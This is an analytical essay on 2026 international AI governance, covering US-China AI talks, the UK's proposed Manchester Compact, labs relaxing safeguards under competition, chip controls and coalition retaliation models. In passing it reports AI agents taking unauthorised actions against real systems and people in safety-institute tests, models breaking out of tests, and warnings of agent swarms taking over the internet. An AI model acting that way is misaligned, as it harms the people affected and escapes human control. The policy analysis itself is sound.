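In August 2026 the State Department drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories that they could not belong to both groups. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft read, as quoted in The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*. Kazakhstan, which has critical minerals, had joined both. The Jerusalem Post reported that Washington hoped to deny China resources for AI. A demand for exclusive membership would turn different rules into separate blocs, the outcome that Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold expect. Countries in one bloc would also find it harder to accept safety tests done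 in the other.

### Trump and Xi

The United States and China have talked directly more than their rival blocs suggest. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

In September the United States and China agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical, except that Washington calls the technology "super intelligence". Before the Shenzhen meeting, Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US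 and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the governments have not explained who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert. These details matter because each government has reasons not to send one. Reporting that a model has broken out of a test also reveals how capable the model is, and a rival might use the report to argue for sanctions. A clear threshold, such as any intrusion into a system in the other country, would make it harder for either government to withhold an alert.

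In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the understanding between Biden and Xi in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump also told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimum guardrails, though they had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

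At the same gathering, Trump rejected global rules while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These positions are compatible if Trump objects to other governments limiting American companies but accepts a bargain with the only country he sees as a rival. Such a bargain would cover the two countries with most of the leading developers, so k, the size of the smallest group that gains by cooperating, could be as low as two. But everything announced so far depends on the two leaders' goodwill, and neither side has promised to limit what its developers build.

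### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a forum of the largest economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives four aims:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
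- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham announced the plan on 30 November 2026 and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. The AI Security Institute had told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing, but did not require them to accept it. He promised the institute would publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit.

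Burnham had already presented Britain as an honest broker in September, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. Britain has an experienced testing institute and no AI law that the United States could resent, which helps it in this role. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of both the United States and China.

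The G20's decisions are not legally binding and normally need every member's support. But when the United States boycotted the November 2025 summit in Johannesburg, the other leaders issued a declaration anyway. A compact without the United States could still commit countries such as Japan, India and Brazil to common reporting and testing, though it would leave out the government with the most direct power over most leading developers.

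A compact that Trump would sign may also be possible. Its aims overlap with those of the White House Accord, and Bessent has said that he wants human judgment to stay in command of the technology. If governments only had to encourage controls and audits like the accord's, the United States could join without changing its policy. Britain would then have to choose between a more demanding compact with fewer signatories and a less demanding one with more, as climate negotiators did with Kyoto and Paris.

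### Safeguards that depend on rivals

AI companies' own rules also account for competitors with weaker safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the safeguards a model needs before release if it could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. It lets OpenAI adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to check first that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, make sure it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

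Relaxing safeguards when a rival's model has none is sensible for one company. Suppose the rival's model causes 100 units of expected harm. Most people who want dangerous help will use that model, so relaxing OpenAI's safeguards might add only 4 units. But if five developers do the same, they add 20 in total. The harm also becomes harder to undo, because the five relaxed models remain available even if a regulator later forces the rival to withdraw its model.

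OpenAI itself decides whether its clause applies. The EU's clause on bank capital worked in a similar way. A downloadable model could trigger OpenAI's clause permanently, because nobody can withdraw such a model. Google DeepMind also warned in its February 2025 framework that it might adopt some safeguards only if others adopted similar ones.

Anthropic changed its policy more sharply. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to pause training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In October 2024 it added a footnote that allowed weaker safeguards if a rival had already created a serious risk by proceeding without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced the promise to pause with a policy that separates steps it will take alone from steps it recommends for the whole industry. Under the new policy, Anthropic would consider delaying development only if it were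 ahead of its competitors and judged the risk of catastrophe significant.

In exchange, Anthropic promised a public safety roadmap, risk reports every three to six months and some outside review. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were advancing rapidly. The company also cited a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety.

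Anthropic had built its reputation on caution, but it gave up its strictest promise because other developers had not matched it. This is the clearest sign of a race to the bottom among developers. The American turn to permissive rules contributed by making it less likely that a federal rule would bind every developer. Competition would have put pressure on the promise even without that turn, because keeping it could have left Anthropic behind and its rivals had no obligation to wait.

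### The September slowdown

Seven months later, Anthropic called for a collective slowdown. On 12 September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined the call. Within nine hours, the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

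Anthropic's two decisions are consistent if the developers are in an assurance game. If Anthropic stopped alone, it would lose its position and the danger would remain, but each company would lose much less if they all stopped together. Public endorsements help because they make each company more confident that the others mean it. But a company gives up nothing by endorsing a stop, and one that secretly kept going at full speed would gain more if the others really slowed down.

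The companies would also need to agree on what slowing down means. They could delay releases, which outsiders can see, but a developer could still improve its models privately. A limit on the computing power used in training would be harder to evade, but someone would have to inspect data centres. American competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree to restrict output risk prosecution unless the government approves. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the agreement was harder to put into practice than to reach.

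The proposal divided the industry, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told developers to "run as fast as you can". Nvidia earns its money from chips, and a slowdown would reduce their sales. The labs also had an interest, because a freeze suits companies that are already ahead. A smaller developer could reasonably ask why the leaders became cautious only after building their lead.

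The administration did not adopt the idea, and the accord that followed on 29 September set no limit on speed. In November Bessent said that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. By that reasoning, a slowdown by American companies alone would be a mistake, and one that included Chinese companies would need an agreement that Trump and Xi have not discussed in public. Anthropic did commit to independent evaluators, which it could do on its own.

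### Moving to escape the rules

Some developers have moved training abroad to get round rules, most clearly export controls. Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American chips have rented computing power in foreign data centres that can. In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to such data centres, AsiaOne reports. Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, which made it easier to deal with American investors. When Meta agreed to buy it, Chinese officials still opened a review of the sale.

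Copyright provides another example. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a British company, for training an image generator on its pictures. Getty dropped the training claim in 2025 because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. The High Court then ruled that the model was not an illegal copy, so offering it in Britain did not break the law against distributing such copies. Stability AI may have trained abroad only because the computers were there, but developers can now see that training abroad may protect them from copyright claims in Britain.

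Safety rules give developers less reason to move, because moving does not free them from the EU's AI Act or American state AI laws. Companies have therefore tended to threaten to withdraw from a market instead of relocating. In May 2023, Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he retracted the statement within days.

Governments are competing for data centres, but cheap electricity, quick permits and access to chips matter more than safety law in deciding where companies build them. Safety law could matter more if a government regulated training directly, for example by capping its speed, as the SAFE AI Act would allow. A developer could then avoid the rule by training elsewhere, unless the law also covered the company's training abroad or the American government used its control over chips to prevent the move.

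## Which regime designs held, and whether they would work for AI

Governments have tried five main designs for keeping rules in place when a large economy stays out.

| Design | What an economy faces if it stays out | How the design fared |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection on entry (ships) | Foreign ports apply the treaty rules to its ships anyway | Worked on ships that call at ports, but tankers that never call escaped |
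| Trade limits on non-parties (ozone) | Members stop trading the controlled goods with it | Every country joined, and members never had to use the limits |
| Collection by others (minimum tax) | Other governments collect the tax it forgoes | Several havens began to collect the tax, but the United States won an exemption |
| Non-binding standards with peer review (bank capital) | Reviewers publish a poor grade | Older minimums survived, but the newest rules are years late |
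| Open pledges (Paris Agreement) | Nothing | Other countries stayed, on promises they wrote themselves |

Inspection, trade limits and tax collection by other countries make it expensive to stay out of a regime. Peer review and open pledges expose an outsider to little more than embarrassment. But none of the first three designs has yet held against an unwilling United States. It enforces many of the shipping treaties itself, belonged to the ozone treaty and won an exemption from the tax. The main proposals for AI borrow from inspection and trade limits, and the United States is now the country most likely to refuse them.

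### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization (IAIO). They model it on the UN's aviation and shipping agencies and on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. It would leave military AI aside and work in five steps:

1. A group of governments founds the IAIO and agrees on minimum safety standards.
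2. Each member writes the standards into its own law. For example, it could license large training projects, the companies that run them, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
3. The IAIO checks each country's laws and whether its regulator can enforce them. It certifies countries and leaves companies to their own governments.
4. Members ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and can also ban exports of AI chips to them.
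5. In the stronger version, a member that doesn't impose the bans loses its own certificate.

The last step deals with free riding, because punishing an outsider is expensive and each member would rather leave it to the others. Suppose the United States has no certificate and Japan wants to keep buying American models. If the bans are optional, Japan can do so and still sell its AI products in Europe, but if they are compulsory, it would lose its certificate and its European customers by buying them. If Japan bought the models anyway, the certified market would shrink and South Korea would find it harder to stay in. Trager and colleagues accept that one key state's exit could lead others to leave in this way, after which the scheme might survive only in its optional version, or not at all.

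The import ban would also cover AI used in developing a product. A German carmaker whose engineers designed a brake with an uncertified American model could not sell the car in Japan, even if the car contained no AI. Border inspectors can't see how engineers designed a brake, which makes this a harder version of Holzinger's problem with foreign factories. Trager and colleagues point to systems that track certified wood from forest to shop, but concede that software is harder to control than physical goods.

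They believe trade law would allow the bans. World Trade Organization rules let governments restrict trade to protect life, health or essential security if they don't discriminate arbitrarily. Restrictions are easier to justify under these rules when they are based on international standards, which the IAIO would supply.

The anti-money-laundering and aviation regimes are encouraging precedents, but the United States helped to found both. The share of countries complying with the money-laundering standards rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, though it is hard to tell whether money laundering fell. In aviation, the American regulator can ban a country's airlines if the country falls short of international standards. President Roosevelt invited other governments to the 1944 conference that created the international aviation agency, and the money-laundering group formed quickly once the American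 and French governments backed it. These cases show what a certification scheme can do when the largest economy enforces it, but they offer little evidence about whether a scheme aimed at that economy would work.

Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter version of the proposal, that a few major players could start the scheme. If the United States stayed out, members would have to give up the leading developers' products, and a ban on chip exports would do little to the country whose companies design most of the chips. If China were the only major player to stay out, the scheme would be much stronger, because members would control the chips China wants.

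Trager and colleagues propose two incentives for leading countries to join the IAIO. It could reserve board seats for them, as the UN's nuclear agency does, and their own regulators would inspect their companies, which would keep technical secrets at home. The drawback is that the countries with the most to hide would inspect their own companies.

### Agreements among middle powers

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that has no frontier developer but matters as a market or a maker of rules. The twenty include the EU. Sixteen have provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing risks, testing models, banning dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting incidents. But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and only the EU requires developers to evaluate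 their models. Almost none of the bodies that test models can act on what they find. If these countries formed a coalition, they would therefore need new laws at home before they could credibly judge other countries' laws.

The AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI have proposed a much more forceful agreement, meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence. It would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Members would then restrict AI-related exports to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider continued dangerous research, all members would respond together, first with targeted sanctions, then embargoes, then complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence. The organisations hope that the United States and China would each join for fear of being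 the last one outside.

The EU, Japan and Britain together exceed the economic threshold, but the population threshold is much harder to meet. Even with South Korea, Canada and Australia, they together have less than a tenth of the world's people, while India alone has almost 18%. Without India, the coalition would need several other very populous countries, such as Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. India belongs to the American-led Pax Silica and has decided that it doesn't need a separate AI law.

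In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht praises the two organisations for being honest about how much pressure their goal requires, but thinks no such group would hold together. The plan gives members no way to back down, and any member could profit by leaving. Washington could offer lower tariffs or easier access to chips to the first member to leave, while the others kept paying for the embargo.

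Leicht argues more broadly that middle powers can't constrain American developers at all. In his view, a law that makes foreign companies change their behavior to keep access to customers works best when it is new and few politicians are paying attention, as with the GDPR. Since then, each new law has met opposition sooner. If an EU rule became very burdensome, a developer could ask the American government to help it escape the rule. He thinks middle powers should instead protect themselves from cyberattacks, other misuse and economic upheaval.

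Leicht wrote in January 2026, before the EU gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. The Commission has since used them to demand information but has not yet forced a developer to do anything expensive, so his prediction is still untested. Preparing for attacks at home also doesn't conflict with regulating foreign models, except that both need money and political attention.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) makes a more modest proposal, that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool computing power, testing and some research, and open their public purchasing to each other's suppliers. This is meant to make them less dependent on either superpower, which would also make strict rules easier to defend. But Japan's Noetra project, which develops models for robots, will run on about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia. Pooling enough to build rival frontier models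 would reduce the dependence further, but according to Reed (2026), Leicht thinks this probably won't happen.

### Conditions attached to chips

Advanced chips are easier to control than software because they are physical and very few companies make them. Governments could attach safety conditions at three points.

| Where the condition applies | How it would work | Who controls that point |
|---|---|---|
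| Sale | A registry records who owns each chip, and makers sell only to countries that meet the standards | Mostly American designers, with one Taiwanese manufacturer |
| Rental | Cloud companies ask what customers are training and refuse unlicensed projects | Five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI computing power |
| The chip itself | A built-in device checks that the chip's use follows agreed rules | The chip's designers, or the governments that license it |

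Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the 71% figure, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines which kind of agreement gives the smallest advantage to the first country to break it. Suppose winning a race to advanced AI is worth 100, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −100 to each country. An agreement that removes the danger and shares the benefits is worth 50 to each. A country that breaks it first restarts the race with a 70% chance of winning if there is no catastrophe.

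| Chance of catastrophe in a race | Value of breaking the agreement | Value of keeping it | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 × 70 − 20 = 36 | 50 | Keep it |
| 5% | 0.95 × 70 − 5 = 61.5 | 50 | Break it |

A government that thinks a race is fairly safe will therefore break an agreement that a more worried government would keep. Chip controls can change that. If the less worried government's chips stopped working properly once it left, its chance of winning might fall from 70% to 55%. Breaking the agreement would then be worth only about 47 even at the lower risk, so it would stay. But that government must not be able to switch the controls off, which is hard to guarantee if its own companies design the chips.

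*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the American research group MIRI, avoids this problem by putting the United States and China in charge. They would form the first executive council, and each could check the other's compliance independently. Members could use sanctions and asset restrictions against outsiders that try to build superintelligence, according to MIRI's *Summary*. The plan requires both countries to take part and has no provision for a refusal by either government.

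Other countries acting alone would reach only a small part of the world's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves about 18% for everyone else. A cloud rule in Europe or Japan could stop an American developer from moving a forbidden training run there, but it couldn't stop a run in Tennessee.

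Such a coalition would still control parts of the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print advanced chips, and the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) says they could be used as a weapon to cut any country off from such chips. But cutting off the United States would not stop its existing data centres, and would invite a harsh response. American export rules already cover some equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. Brookings advises against threatening to withhold supplies.

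If China stayed out and the United States took part, the controls would have more effect. Huawei will probably make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought China computing power equal to about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total. The true figure could be less than half that or more than double. A registry would have to catch many more diverted chips than today's controls do.

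Export controls also lose support when governments use them against rivals. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, warns that controls aimed at particular countries weaken the shared system that limits the spread of weapons technology. Countries might see a safety condition on chips as another American attempt to hold China back.

Rules based on computing power could also miss capable models. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, a downloadable model, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. It scored almost as well on Epoch's general index as OpenAI's GPT-5, which by a rough estimate took eleven times as much computation. Kimi K2.5 falls below the thresholds in the EU's AI Act and the American state laws. The lower example threshold in the certification proposal, 10²⁴, would cover it, but also many less capable models. Trager and colleagues expected regulators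 to keep adjusting the threshold.

### Four features that strain these designs

Models used remotely don't pass through customs, but regulators can still fine a developer that sells to European businesses, or order payment firms and app stores to stop dealing with it. They have much less power over a developer with no European assets or customers, or people who disguise their location. Lancieri and colleagues expect partial evasion when governments lack the skill or political will to close these gaps.

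Remote access also makes it easier to treat markets differently. Tests and safeguards built in during training still cover users everywhere, but Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that a company can supply full safety documents only in Europe. A developer can also choose country by country whether to turn off a filter that blocks dangerous answers.

Downloadable weights weaken every design that depends on stopping something at a border. Epoch AI found that the best downloadable models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at eight to ten months on tests whose questions aren't public, so developers can't train on the answers. A ban on a dangerous closed model therefore delays the public's ability to download something similar by somewhere between four and ten months. Defenders can use that time to repair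 software or prepare vaccines. Afterwards, cloud companies could still refuse to run an unlicensed model for millions of users, but they couldn't stop a small group from running it on its own computers.

Harm can also come from a model that no customer has used. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen cases, over ten test runs, of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people. Inspecting models when they enter a foreign market comes too late for such cases. Certification would cover them if the developer's home government had joined, because the IAIO would judge how well that government supervises development. If it hadn't joined, a strict jurisdiction could still demand records of internal tests as a condition of sale. But that gives no leverage over a developer that keeps its best model for its own research and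 is willing to forgo foreign sales of it.

The concentration of chips and developers may be the hardest problem. The ozone treaty's members could threaten outsiders because they controlled goods that the outsiders wanted. In AI, the most likely defector has most of the computing power and leading developers, and the others want to buy from it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* cites the law professor Simon Chesterman's 2023 observation that those best able to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so. Strict jurisdictions' main leverage is access to their customers, who would also lose out if companies withdrew their products.

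### What retaliation would cost

The American government has several ways to hurt a strict jurisdiction besides tariffs. Brookings lists licences for advanced chips, restrictions in cloud contracts, pressure through military alliances, and duties on semiconductors in the name of national security. It also notes that the State Department, in a draft letter to its AI partners, objects to any "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". That wording doesn't mention China, so it could cover a safety coalition among American allies.

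A larger group can withstand retaliation better only if its members share the cost. Suppose strict rules are worth 5 to each member, and retaliation by the United States would cost a member 8. A member that bears this loss alone will give in, however large the group is, and the United States loses nothing because it never has to carry out the threat. The others can keep a threatened member in the group by paying it 3. Breaking up the group is worth 5.5 to the United States, and retaliation costs it 1 in lost trade for each member it punishes, so it would be willing to punish up to five members at once.

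| Members | Members left to pay if five are under threat | Each pays | Does the group hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 7.5 | No |
| 8 | 3 | 5 | Barely |
| 9 | 4 | 3.75 | Yes |
| 15 | 10 | 1.5 | Yes |

If the United States lost 2 for each member it punished instead of 1, it would punish at most two, and a group of four would hold. A few countries that matter to American companies therefore protect a regime better than many that don't. The minimum tax is a warning because more than 135 countries had agreed to it but had no arrangement to compensate those that a retaliatory American tax would hit.

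The most plausible group for AI is the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea. Together they form a market that American developers would not want to lose, and they supply chip-making machines, memory and materials that American companies need. A law in force since 2023 also lets the EU respond jointly when a foreign government uses trade to force a policy change. The group's weak point is defence, because Japan and South Korea rely on American troops and European governments rely on NATO. No payment from the other members would make up for losing that protection.

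Money also can't replace a model or chip that a country can no longer buy. Brookings suggests stockpiling chips, making software easy to move between suppliers and keeping downloadable models as a reserve. These measures would take years, and the reserve would make the coalition rely partly on the models that are hardest to control under its own safety rules.

### Cheaper checks, insurers and buyers

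Some AI safety coordination may not need a treaty. If a reliable safety test cost a government very little, one country could run it and publish the results for everyone, so it would matter less if other governments waited for someone else to pay. Developers would also have less reason to leave a strict market, because they would lose less time and money by staying. Cheap tests could show what a model can do, but not how carefully its developer behaves before handing it over.

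Customers can also demand safety. Trager and colleagues note that sustainably harvested wood sells for more when it carries a trusted certificate. Schwab and colleagues cite a forecast that voluntary commitments on AI will turn into shared tests and market expectations that work like regulation. A bank might refuse to buy a model without an independent audit, and a developer that wants the contract would agree to one whatever its government's position. But the bank mostly cares whether the model leaks its data or makes expensive mistakes, and has much less reason to ask whether it could help a stranger make a weapon.

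Insurers similarly have little reason to worry about damage beyond their policy limits. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. If the developer's policy pays out at most $500 million, the insurer expects to lose only $500,000 a year and will set its price accordingly. It will press the developer hard about ordinary accidents, but hardly at all about a catastrophe this large.

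Governments can use their own spending to ask more of suppliers. Brookings suggests that hospitals, power grids, railways and telecoms networks should favour suppliers that meet shared requirements for security and reliability. A group of countries could add safety audits to those requirements without certifying developers or banning products. Washington could still object, but a buyer's choice would be harder to attack than a ban. The requirement would affect developers only as far as they wanted the sales, and someone other than the developer would have to pay to audit downloadable models.
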